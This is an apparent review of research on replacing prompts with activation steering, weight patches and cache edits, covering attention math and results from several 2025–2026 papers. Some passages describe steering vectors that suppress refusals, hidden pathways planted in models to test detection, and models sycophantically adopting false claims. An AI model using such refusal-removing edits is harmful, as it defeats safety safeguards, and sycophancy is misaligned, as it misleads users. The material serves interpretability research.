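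Capitals, like the dictionary, require a different answer for each input, but the model already knows the capitals and the instruction only has to make it recall them. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found that one vector is nearly enough for this in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They averaged the shift that 16 worked examples caused at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, and built the average into the weights as a constant. The model then named 89.5 percent of capitals correctly, compared with 97.0 percent with the examples in the prompt. The model and prompts differ from those in the Gemma tests, but the result suggests that capitals failed there because of how the patch was estimated, not because each country needs a separate shift.

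One likely cause is averaging over every token. If nine tokens need no shift and the tenth needs a shift of 2, the mean is 0.2, a tenth of what that token needs. Skianis and Likas avoided this by measuring only at the last token, but a constant large enough for that token disturbs everything else, and it nearly tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. When they used a detector that responds to the prompt's format to control the same kind of vector, perplexity didn't change.

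The constant vector also did much worse on other tasks. It scored 48.4 percent on translation into French and below 1 percent on doubling a number or adding seven, compared with more than 80 percent with examples in the prompt.

Skianis and Likas also tried the rank-one formula, averaging the patches for 16 queries at one layer. This scored 12.8 percent over six tasks, compared with 56.2 percent for the constant vector and 89.3 percent for examples in the prompt. They didn't run the algorithm from Mazzawi and colleagues, and they warn that a better version than theirs may exist. Theirs patches only the MLP's input matrices and omits the added vector that residual connections require. Averaging patches is also weaker than regression. If two tokens have perpendicular activations, each patch does nothing for the other token, so the average gives each token only half its correction.

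#### New wordings

A detector solves one problem but depends on the prompt's wording. Skianis and Likas also gave four frontier models access to the small model's weights and asked them to install each task without training. Most often, the frontier models wrote the average shift into a few MLP units that respond to the test's "Input: … Output:" format. The edits were about as accurate as putting examples in the prompt. But when the researchers switched to a question-and-answer format, accuracy with the edits from one of the four models, Claude Fable 5.1, fell to 13 percent, while examples in the prompt still gave 89 percent.

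Showing an editor more wordings mainly improved its edits on those wordings. When GPT-6 Astra was shown four wordings in advance, its edits scored 83.8 percent on the original and 76.0 percent on the other three, but only 20.9 percent on five it wasn't shown. Edits from editors shown only one wording scored 5 to 7 percent on those five. With examples in the prompt, the model scored 79.9 percent on them. When the prompt is present, attention compares each new query with it, whereas a patch has only the responses that someone fitted in advance.

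#### Keeping part of the context

*PatchKV* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight patch to supplement the context instead of replacing it. The method compresses a long document's key-value cache, then uses ridge regression to fit a change to each MLP's output matrix so that the blocks' outputs with the compressed cache are close to their outputs with the full cache. Because the later questions are unknown, the method fits the patch on text derived from the document.

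The text used to fit the patch makes a large difference. On a question-answering dataset, with a compression ratio of 0.2, perplexity was 8.8 with the full cache and 18.2 with the compressed one. A patch fitted while the model processed a repetition of the document lowered perplexity to 12.2. One fitted on the model's answers to general requests, such as a request to collect the key facts, lowered it only to 17.0.

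## Reproducing a prompt by editing tokens already in the context

Most of the substitutes so far change how the model processes the response tokens, whereas a prompt adds earlier tokens for them to attend to. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu examine whether a steering vector can work like a prompt if it is added to a token already in the context, such as the last token of the question. With the right vector, attending to the edited token gives later tokens what they would have got from attending to both the original token and an extra prompt token. The edited token then acts as an artificial relay token.

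### Merging two tokens into one

Consider one head at one response position. Let $t$ be the last token of the question and $p$ a one-token prompt placed after it. As in the softmax split, $w$ is a token's attention weight before normalisation and $v$ is its value. The rest of the context has total weight $W_R$ and average value $v_R$, and is the same in both runs. Leaving out the output matrix, the head's output with the prompt is

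$$\mathbf{o}_{\mathrm{prompt}} = \frac{w_t \mathbf{v}_t + w_p \mathbf{v}_p + W_R \mathbf{v}_R}{w_t + w_p + W_R}.$$

Now remove the prompt and edit $t$ so that it has a new weight $w'$ and a new value $\mathbf{v}'$. The output becomes

$$\mathbf{o}_{\mathrm{edit}} = \frac{w' \mathbf{v}' + W_R \mathbf{v}_R}{w' + W_R}.$$

The two outputs are equal if the edited token has the combined weight of both tokens and the weighted average of their values:

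$$w' = w_t + w_p, \qquad \mathbf{v}' = \frac{w_t \mathbf{v}_t + w_p \mathbf{v}_p}{w_t + w_p}.$$

For example, let $t$ have weight 1 and value 1, let $p$ have weight 1 and value 3, and let the rest of the context have weight 2 and value 0. With the prompt, the output is $(1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1$. The edited token needs weight 2 and value 2, which gives $(4 + 0)/4 = 1$. With neither the prompt nor the edit, the output would be 1/3.

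A single vector $\mathbf{r}$, added to the activation of $t$, has to produce both changes. Let $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the matrices that turn activations into keys and values, and let $\pi = w_p/(w_t + w_p)$ be the prompt token's part of the combined weight. Moving the activation of $t$ a fraction $\pi$ of the way towards that of $p$ gives exactly the right value. It also changes the token's weight, but never by enough. The attention score has to rise by $\ln\big((w_t + w_p)/w_t\big)$, and this move changes it by only $\pi \ln(w_p/w_t)$. The shortfall simplifies to

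$$-\pi \ln \pi - (1 - \pi)\ln(1 - \pi),$$

which is always positive and is largest when the two tokens have equal weight, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Zhu and Zhu make up the shortfall with a vector $\mathbf{z}$ that the value matrix maps to zero. Adding $\mathbf{z}$ changes the token's key, and therefore its weight, without changing its value. The complete edit is

$$\mathbf{r} = \pi(\mathbf{h}_p - \mathbf{h}_t) + \mu\,\mathbf{z}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sqrt{d_k}\,\big[-\pi \ln \pi - (1 - \pi)\ln(1 - \pi)\big]}{\mathbf{q}\cdot W_K \mathbf{z}}.$$

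The construction needs only one such $\mathbf{z}$ that changes the score for the given query. This requirement is easy to meet for a single head because, if activations have 4,096 entries and values have 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged.

A model with two-entry activations can reproduce the example. Each token's value is its first entry, its key is its second entry, and the query is 1. Token $t$ starts at (1, 0), $p$ is at (3, 0) and two other tokens are at (0, 0), so every token has weight $e^0 = 1$. Moving $t$ halfway to $p$ adds (1, 0) to $t$, and the invisible component adds (0, 0.69). The edited token is at (2, 0.69), with value 2 and weight $e^{0.69} \approx 2$.

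### Queries that break the match

The edit was fitted to one query, but each response token has its own. If the query in the example is 2 instead of 1, the original tokens still have weight 1 each, so the prompted output is still 1. The edited token's weight rises to $e^{1.39} = 4$, which raises the edited output to 8/6, or 1.33. With a query of 0, the edited output is 0.67.

The match can also break because the right average can change from one query to another. If $t$ and $p$ had different keys, another query might give $p$ three times the weight of $t$. The weighted average of their values would then be 2.5, but the edited token's value would still be 2.

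The match therefore holds if a new query doesn't change the difference between the scores of $p$ and $t$ or the amount that the edit adds to the score of $t$. These quantities are dot products with the query, so changing the query in any direction perpendicular to both $\mathbf{k}_p - \mathbf{k}_t$ and $W_K\mathbf{r}$ preserves the match. With 128-entry queries, these directions span at least 126 dimensions. But an unconstrained change to the query will almost always have some component outside them.

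For those cases, Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most linearly. Let $\rho$ be the distance from the new query to the nearest one that preserves the match, and let $D$ be the largest distance between any two values in the context, including the prompt's. Then

$$\|\mathbf{o}_{\mathrm{edit}} - \mathbf{o}_{\mathrm{prompt}}\| \le \frac{D}{4\sqrt{d_k}}\big(2\|\mathbf{k}_p - \mathbf{k}_t\| + \|W_K\mathbf{r}\|\big)\,\rho.$$

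The 4 appears because a token's share of attention changes by at most a quarter of the change in its score. In the example, $D$ is 3 and the keys of $t$ and $p$ are equal. For a query of 2, which is at distance 1, the bound is 0.52 and the actual error is 0.33. The error also can't exceed $D$, however far the query moves.

Unlike constant steering of the response, the edit also reproduces the way the prompt's effect is diluted as the context grows. The edited token's attention weight equals the combined weight of the two tokens it replaces, so the match holds at any length as long as this equality holds for the queries involved.

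All of this assumes that the token attending to the context has the same activation in both runs, as do all the other tokens before the edit. The proof covers one layer and leaves out normalisation and positional encoding. In a real model, an edit in one layer changes the queries, keys and values in the layers above, and soon the generated words too. Zhu and Zhu therefore don't claim that prompting and steering are equivalent over a full run.

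### Longer prompts and more edited tokens

The same construction works when the prompt has $m$ tokens and the researcher adds one vector to $k$ existing tokens, which may include tokens of the response. The vector multiplies the weights of all $k$ tokens by the same factor and adds a fixed amount to their average value. The right vector gives the $k$ tokens the total weight and average value of all $k + m$ tokens.

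The match is harder to preserve, however. A new query must now leave unchanged both the relative scores of all $k + m$ tokens and the factor that the edit applies, which imposes up to $k + m$ conditions. With 128-entry queries, a twelve-token prompt and one edited token, the query can still change in at least 115 dimensions without breaking the match. Editing five tokens lowers this minimum to 111. The edited tokens all receive the same vector, so each additional one adds a condition without adding any freedom.

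Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose attention includes the normalisation and position encoding that the proofs omit. As they lengthened the prompt or edited more tokens, the number of safe dimensions fell and the mismatch between prompted and edited outputs tended to grow. They also fitted a vector for a four-token prompt, adding it to one input token and three response tokens, and then perturbed the query. The error was very small for queries in the safe set and increased with distance from it.

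These results confirm that the geometry applies to real attention. But the perturbations were random, so the results don't measure how far the queries in an actual response move from the safe set. That distance determines whether one edit could replace a prompt for a whole paragraph.

### One vector for every head

A layer has many heads, and each computes a different key and value from the same edited activation. This removes the freedom that made the single-head case easy. With 32 heads and 128-entry values, the values have 4,096 entries in total, as many as the activation, so there may be no way to change the activation without changing some head's key or value.

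Only the sum of the heads' outputs reaches the residual stream, so errors in different heads can cancel, and the heads don't all have to match. Zhu and Zhu show with two-head examples that a common vector exists in some cases but not in others.

In one example, head 1 takes a token's value from its first entry and its attention score from its second, while head 2 does the reverse. Both $t$ and $p$ are at (−1, −1), and there is one other token at (0, 0). With the prompt, each head outputs about −0.42. Without $p$, editing $t$ could reproduce that output in either head, but not in both at once. Lowering $t$'s first entry makes its value in head 1 more negative but also reduces head 2's attention to $t$. If the two heads have equal outputs, the lowest they can reach is about −0.28.

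Suppose the layer adds the two heads' outputs, and the target total is −0.85. An edited token at (−1.70, 0) produces exactly this total, with −0.85 from head 1 and 0 from head 2, even though neither head's output matches its own target.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) avoids the conflict by editing the cache directly. It changes the stored keys and values of a chosen token once, after the model has processed the prompt. Each head, or small group of heads, has its own entries in the cache, so a researcher can in principle set the weight and value in each one separately. The paper proposes this method for stability, because repeated activation steering changes each new token and passes the change up through the layers, where it can build up. The cached entries don't pass through the network again.

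### Steering only the start

If later tokens can get the information they need from an edited token, steering may not have to continue throughout the response. Zhu and Zhu test this idea with a method they call Prefix Steering, which adds a vector starting at the last input token and stops after a set number of tokens, usually one or five. When only one token is steered, the model writes the entire response without further intervention. Unlike prefix-tuning, the method adds no positions to the context.

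This test uses ordinary difference-in-means vectors, not the vector from the theorem, which depends on the prompt, the context and the query and so would need recalculating for each case. To compare the two kinds, Zhu and Zhu fitted a vector across all heads in OLMo 3 7B to reproduce a safety prompt's effect on attention at the first response token. The fitted vector had a positive cosine similarity with the difference in means at every layer they examined, which they describe as partial alignment. The behavioural results can therefore show that a brief edit works, but they are only weak evidence that it works by imitating a prompt's effect on attention.

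#### Trading positions for strength

Steering fewer tokens may require a larger coefficient. Suppose full steering adds $\lambda\mathbf{r}$ at several positions and a researcher wants the same effect on a later token from position $j$ alone. If attention weights stay as they were, the required coefficient is

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i w_i}{w_j},$$

where the sum covers all the positions that full steering would have changed. With $k$ equally weighted positions, this is $k\lambda$. If there are two positions with a quarter and three-quarters of the attention, steering only the first requires $4\lambda$, while steering only the second requires $1.33\lambda$.

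The formula is exact when adding $\mathbf{r}$ leaves attention scores unchanged, and Zhu and Zhu bound the error when it doesn't. In OLMo 3 7B, they compared one steered token with 128 steered tokens at a coefficient of 0.1. Of the coefficients they tried, the one the formula predicted gave the closest attention outputs on average. It may not be the best coefficient for behaviour, because matching full steering exactly would also reproduce its side effects.

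#### Results on four models

Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, ending a maths solution with the answer in a LaTeX box, and ending one with the answer in plain text. They compared Prefix Steering with steering every token and with a system prompt such as "Respond politely and respectfully." They also measured how much each method reduced accuracy, using multiple-choice questions for the first three tasks and the maths problems themselves for the other two.

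Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of full steering and preserved more accuracy, though full steering sometimes had a stronger effect. Prompting performed well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering was better at producing refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

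They chose each coefficient from only four sizes, which increased by factors of ten. The best size for full steering might lie between two of these, so a finer search could narrow the gap. However, *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) also finds that steering every token degrades the output. In its test of Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 27.2 when steering a fifth of the tokens and 48.6 when steering all of them. Repetition also increased.

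*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a compromise for multi-step reasoning tasks, which is to apply the vector strongly at first and then weaken it gradually. Zhu and Zhu tried two such schedules in OLMo 3 7B, along with two methods that set the coefficient from the model's current state. Some had a stronger effect than Prefix Steering, but none was consistently better on both behaviour and accuracy.

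Most surprisingly, steering at the very start influenced the answer's format, even though the required format appears only in the last line, after reasoning that could take up most of a 4,096-token limit. Zhu and Zhu made these vectors by averaging, over 50 problems, the change that a format instruction caused in the last input token's activation. Each vector therefore approximates the prompt's average effect at one token, and supplying only that part of the effect was often enough.

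### Vectors trained for the question alone

Zhu and Zhu reuse vectors made for general steering, while Bao and colleagues train a vector specifically for a few tokens of the question, learning its direction and coefficient together. On AxBench, the best version of their method scored higher than prompting in Gemma-2-2B (0.80 vs. 0.70) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.10 vs. 1.06), but lower in Gemma-2-9B.

The choice of tokens matters more than their number. On ten concepts in Qwen2.5-32B, steering the first two and last two tokens of the question gave the best overall score, 1.16. Steering only the first four tokens scored 0.94, and steering only the last four scored 1.08. Steering the whole question expressed the concept more strongly than steering the first two and last two tokens, but lowered the overall score to 0.88 because the answers got worse in other ways.

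Bao and colleagues also tested the vectors on maths problems preceded by worked examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and the overall AxBench score. Both kinds of vector were trained with the same objective.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, solved | Gemma-2-2B, score | Qwen2.5-32B, solved | Qwen2.5-32B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | – | 97.0 | – |
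| Prompt | 61.0 | 1.03 | 93.4 | 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 5.6 | 0.70 | 6.9 | 0.90 |
| Vector on four input tokens | 50.3 | 0.39 | 79.2 | 1.08 |

Steering every token leaves the models almost unable to solve the problems. Steering four tokens does much less damage, but the smaller model also expresses the concept much less. This may be partly because the four tokens are diluted among about a thousand others. Four-token steering works better in Qwen2.5-32B, though, and the prompt scores highest in both models.

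The four-token vector works better than the prompt when the user's text opposes the concept. In Qwen2.5-32B, when requests told the model to avoid the concept, the prompt's score fell to 0.13, while the four-token vector scored 0.78 and the vector applied to every token scored 0.93.

Bao and colleagues conclude that vectors made for every token can't simply be moved to the question. In their tests, these vectors had cosine similarities below 0.25 with vectors made for the question. This seems to conflict with Prefix Steering, which uses an ordinary difference in means at a single token. One likely explanation is that the behaviours differ. AxBench requires specific content, such as references to dates, whereas refusal and politeness are general traits, which Bao and colleagues say are easier to steer with a difference in means. Zhu and Zhu also chose new coefficients for short interventions.

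### What carries the effect forward

Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations for the lasting effect of a brief edit. The edit might put the model into a persistent internal state that later tokens pick up through the cache. Or it might change the first few words, which then act as context for the rest. In their refusal example, they steer the model only at the last input token, and it begins its reply with "Sorry" and continues to refuse. That opening would probably lead to a refusal even if nothing of the edit remained in the cache. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

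Swapping the text between runs, as in tests of prompts, can separate the effect of the words from the effect of the hidden state. Researchers take a response written under steering and run it through the model again without steering, which keeps the words but recomputes the cache. Any effect that remains comes from the words, and any additional effect seen with the original cache comes from the hidden state.

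Berg and Kaiser used this method on seven open models in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026). Each model "visited" two places with meaningless names, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. During visits to one place, the researchers added a vector for positive or negative feelings. They turned it off before asking the model which place it wanted to continue in. In OLMo 2 32B, positive steering made the model favour that place even with a clean cache, so the text accounted for part of the effect. The effect was larger with the original cache.

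In a second experiment, the model wrote all the text without steering, and Berg and Kaiser applied the vector only while the model processed the finished text. The words were identical in every condition, but steering still moved the choice by a similar amount. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. Five of the seven models showed a robust effect through the cache. A hidden state can therefore persist after the steering that caused it stops. This doesn't show that editing one token would be enough to move the choice, since the steering covered whole passages and its effect grew with the number of visits.

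*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) found a smaller effect from a briefer edit. The researchers altered one MLP's output just before a model answered with a number, then removed the edit. They kept the first digit as 1 with and without the edit, and looked at the second digit. Without the edit, the model preferred 17 to 15 by 0.39 in log-probability. Copying in cached state from only two layers of the edited run narrowed the gap to 0.10, though the answer remained 17. The edit therefore still had some influence even though the text so far was the same.

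*VERS* (2026) provides evidence for the other explanation. It steers Qwen3-1.7B at paragraph breaks while the model reasons, to stop it from repeatedly doubting its work. The researchers ran the text of 789 steered answers through the model both with and without steering. Steering changed the probability of the token immediately after a steered break by a median factor of 793. For the other 1.9 million tokens, which the edits could reach only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1 percent of the factors were between 0.8 and 1.2. The edits evidently changed the later text by changing the first word of each paragraph.

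These findings may not conflict. Most tokens in a chain of reasoning gain little from attending to a paragraph break, whereas a choice between two places depends directly on the passages about them. A cached edit could have almost no effect on most of a response and still matter at the few tokens whose queries match it.

The final line of a maths answer might be one of those tokens. To find out, researchers could edit an input token, insert reasoning from an unsteered run after it, and see which format the model uses for its answer. They could also keep the reasoning from the steered run but remove the edit from the cache. If only the first test produces the steered format, the edit affects the answer through the cache, and if only the second does, the edit affects it through the text of the reasoning.

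## Checking whether a substitute works the way the prompt does

A substitute and a prompt can lead to the same answer through different computations. Saying that they work the same way could mean that the substitute gives the same outputs, that it produces the same activations, or that later layers use it in the same way. Each claim needs its own evidence. To compare outputs, researchers can look at responses, or next-token probabilities on fixed text, for questions not used to build the substitute. To compare activations, they have to measure the difference directly, for instance as a relative error, at every layer and position where the substitute should match. To test how later layers use the substitute, they have to change something that those layers combine with the edited activation and check that the output changes accordingly.

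If the activations match at every position that later layers attend to, those layers receive identical inputs, so the outputs and any later use of the activations must match too. But matching outputs don't guarantee that the activations match or that later computation will use them the same way. Suppose a model is tracking a time, currently 2 o'clock, and the next instruction is to add two hours. An edit makes it answer "five" instead of "four". The edit may have changed the stored time to 3 o'clock, or it may only have made the word "five" more likely. Changing the instruction to "add four hours" distinguishes the two, because the answer becomes "seven" if the stored time changed and stays "five" if the edit only made that word more likely.

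### An edit that later layers treat as a state

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task in which the correct result of such a test is known in advance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write the state after each move. Each state consists of a running tally, which doesn't depend on the order of the moves, and a hidden bit, which does. They used two sets of rules for updating the bit, taken from the mathematical groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$.

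They edited the layer 12 activation at the token where the hidden bit had just appeared in the text, so as to represent the opposite bit, and left the written token unchanged. The edit was the difference between the average activations for the two states, restricted to 16 directions. They scored only cases in which the edited and original states lead to different next bits. The model's next bit followed from the edited state in 80 percent of cases under the $Q_8$ rules and 91 percent under the $D_8$ rules, compared with about 2 percent for edits of the same rank in random directions.

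The edit did more than change the model's answer, because the model also applied the next move to the edited state. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and swapped the move, the next bit changed to suit the new move. They also copied in an activation from a real example in which the same state had led to the opposite bit. The model followed the current move in 80 percent of cases under $Q_8$ and 90 percent under $D_8$, and gave the copied example's bit in the rest. When the model wrote the whole sequence itself, its final answer agreed with the edited state 72 and 85 percent of the time. The main result held in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93 and 94 percent.

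The same edit did no better than chance in models trained on the same moves but given only the final answers. The editable state therefore came from training the model to write down its states, and an ordinary chat model may not store an instruction in a form that is so easy to edit.

Shih and colleagues then steered the $Q_8$ model with a function vector, the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. It produced the intended next state in 64 percent of held-out cases, compared with 80 percent for the direct edit. The two edits would look similar if judged only by their outputs, but the function vector changed the activation by about twice as much, and only 6 to 13 percent of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that hold the state.

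### Function vectors and the natural shift

Most tasks have no known state to edit, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker idea, which they call the correspondence hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a function vector recreates the activation the model would have had at that layer if the prompt had demonstrated the task. If so, copying in that activation should make the model perform the task, and so should adding a function vector whose norm is no larger than that of the shift demonstrations produce.

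For each model, they chose a task and layer where steering had a strong effect. Qwen2.5-7B turned present-tense verbs into the past tense, steered at layer 7, and Llama 3.1 8B translated English into Spanish, steered at layer 8. Each prompt had ten worked examples and came in two versions, one with correct answers and one with the same answers shuffled. They made all the edits to the shuffled version, at the final token of the prompt. The natural shift is the difference between the two versions' activations at that token.

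The score starts from the log-probability of the right answer minus that of another answer from the same task. For each edit, it is

$$E = \frac{\text{average gain in this margin from the edit}}{\text{average gain from copying the correct prompt's activations at all later layers}}.$$

The reference in the denominator copies the activation at the steered layer and every layer above it. Because the top layer determines the next token, the reference should be close to the effect of the correct prompt. The table gives the results over 64 new prompts per model.

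| Edit at the final prompt token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activations, all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, size of the natural shift | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural shift, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural shift from other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
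| Function vector for a different task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

Both predictions fail. Copying the correct activation at one layer gives less than 2 percent of the reference gain, and a function vector scaled to the length of the natural shift has almost no effect. The vectors that work are 77 times as long as the median natural shift in Qwen and 26 times in Llama.

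The ratios depend partly on the baseline. The shuffled prompt contains the same words as the correct one, so the shift between them is probably much smaller than the shift from a prompt with no examples. A function vector also has no baseline subtracted from it. But the steering starts from the shuffled prompt, so the shift from there to the correct prompt is the right comparison for testing whether the vector restores what shuffling removed.

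The other directions show that a vector's effect depends on more than its length. In Llama, only the function vector for the task has a clear positive effect. The prompt's shift doesn't, even when scaled up to the same length, so the function vector can't be just a longer version of that shift. In Qwen, the effect is much less specific to the task, because a vector for a different task works at least as well as the right one, though a random direction is still weaker.

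#### Removing the vector and swapping the labels

A steering vector might start a process that continues without it. To test this, Shih and colleagues added function vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them again at a later one, in 14 cases covering four tasks. If the layers in between had turned the vector into another representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. It disappeared unless they waited to subtract until about layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. By those depths, unrelated vectors could also affect the answer, so the surviving effect may not be specific to the task.

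The test could miss a representation that the model had built. If the intervening layers have already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it pushes the activation too far the other way, which might destroy that representation.

Another possibility is that the vector signals "give the correct answer" in some abstract way. Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the assignment. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the vector's effects on the margin of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct and when label 1 is correct. Then

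$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}.$$

$S$ measures how far the effect follows the correct answer, and $T$ measures how far it favors one label. An abstract signal for correctness might have effects of 1 and −1, which would give $S = 1$ and $T = 0$. The measured $S$ was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so the vectors pushed slightly against the correct answer. $T$ was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93 percent of pairs and Llama on 70 percent.

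#### What a failed patch leaves open

These results come from two model-task pairs, each tested at one layer and one position. Shih and colleagues caution that the contrast between Qwen and Llama isn't general, because the task, layer and steering strength differ along with the model.

Some set of activations might still reproduce the prompt's effect, even though copying one layer's activation failed to. Suppose correct examples add 0.1 to the margin by layer 7 and another 0.2 in each of 20 later layers, for a total of 4.1. Copying the layer 7 activation then recovers only 0.1, or about 2 percent, because the later layers still attend to the shuffled examples, whose activations the patch doesn't change. If the answer needs information from two positions at once, copying either one alone may do nothing. The same can be true of two layers, as in the tests by Bigoulaeva and colleagues.

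A more specific reason to expect failure in this experiment is that the attention heads that supplied the function vectors are all in layers above the ones Shih and colleagues patched. Those heads haven't run by layer 7 or 8, so the copied activation can't contain their output. Hendel and colleagues succeeded by copying a single activation, but at a middle layer. Repeating the copy one layer at a time would show at which layer, if any, the final token's activation holds enough information for the copy to work.

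The narrower conclusion, that the function vector doesn't do what the prompt does at the layers tested, seems secure. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise conclude that popular steering methods don't faithfully reproduce how prompting works.

### Whether an unusual activation means a different mechanism

Adding a vector 77 times the size of the natural shift presumably produces activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that much smaller edits can do this too. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, although both entries are normal. They also found unusual activations with several standard methods, including mean differences.

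Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, but harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the edit may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. An unusual pathway may not matter to someone who only wants a more polite model, but it would refute the claim that a vector works the way a prompt does.

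An edit's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether it works the way the prompt does. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt in the benchmark, and switching them off showed which successful edits had relied on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, edits that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to the natural activations than genuine successes were. One likely reason is that a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the answer.

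A test further downstream did better. Liu and Chen limited each later MLP neuron to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the preference for the answer disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect detection) when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

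In unmodified models, the same test flagged none of the successful whole-activation patches and at most 0.2 percent of the successful mean-difference edits. This is some reassurance about ordinary steering vectors, though the test would have missed unusual combinations. Liu and Chen also enlarged mean differences by at most 5 times, so their result doesn't cover vectors 26 or 77 times the natural shift. A very long vector is a good reason to run a downstream test, but its length alone doesn't prove that the mechanism is different.

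### Prompts as evidence and steering as a prior

A more unified picture comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as having a certain personality. In Bayesian reasoning, the log-odds of a hypothesis, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are the prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. On their account, worked examples in a prompt add evidence, while steering changes the prior. Their formula is

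$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the concept, $b$ is the starting point, $m$ is the size of the steering vector, and $N$ is the number of examples. The numbers $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted to the data. With $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model becomes more likely than not to show the behaviour:

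$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model needs 16 examples without steering but only 4 when $m = 1$. Modest steering can therefore have a large effect on a prompt that is close to the threshold.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and outlook, such as whether a narcissistic statement is something the model would say. They put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt and added difference-in-means vectors of various sizes to the activations. They fitted the formula to the average probability over many prompts, leaving out some vector sizes each time, and used it to predict the results for those sizes. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation was about the same for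 two other models of similar size and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Separate behavioural evidence supports treating prompt content as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* attached a false claim to a question and varied the stated past accuracy of the claim's source. Four frontier models adopted the claim more often when the stated accuracy was higher.

The formula fits averages better than individual responses, and with very large vectors the answers drift towards chance, however many examples the prompt contains. The labels are also partly a matter of interpretation, because behaviour alone can't establish that steering changes the prior. Steering adds a constant to the log-odds, and a fixed piece of extra evidence would do the same.

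#### Why adding up in behaviour is not adding up in activations

The log-odds for one question are a single number, while an activation has thousands of entries, so different changes to the activation can have the same effect on the log-odds. For example, if the log-odds are the sum of the activation's first two entries, a prompt that shifts those entries by (2, 0) and an added vector of (0, 2) each raise the log-odds by 2. Together they raise them by 4, so their effects on the log-odds add up even though the two shifts are perpendicular. The effects on the log-odds can also add up when the shifts in the activation don't. This would happen if the activation had a third entry that doesn't affect the log-odds and jumps to 5 only when the prompt and the vector are both present.

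Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue the opposite of Bigelow and colleagues. They prove that adding the same vector at every position almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. There are only countably many prompts, so their activations are countably many points in a continuous space. For any given prompt, the squared distance between its activation and the steered one is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it has probability zero of being zero when the weights are drawn at random. Mishra and colleagues find weights for which the distance isn't zero, so a match has probability zero, and ordinary training doesn't change this. A vector designed to produce a match at one token almost surely fails to produce one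 at the next.

The theorem concerns exact matches. Moving a natural activation by a billionth in a random direction would also produce an activation that no prompt matches exactly, but the change would have no practical effect. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches for future work. The result also doesn't apply to the prompt-induced shift Δ, because adding Δ gives the prompted activation by definition.

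Their experiments, on models of about a billion parameters or fewer, compared the activations produced by a vector that stops a model refusing requests with those produced by prompts containing up to 64 examples of compliance. With 32 or 64 examples, the prompt also overcame refusals, yet its activations were further from the steered ones than those of a prompt with no examples. This is evidence that the two methods reach similar behaviour through different activations. But a long prompt also changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, which all count towards the distance. Testing a prompt with 64 unrelated examples would show how much of the gap is due to length.

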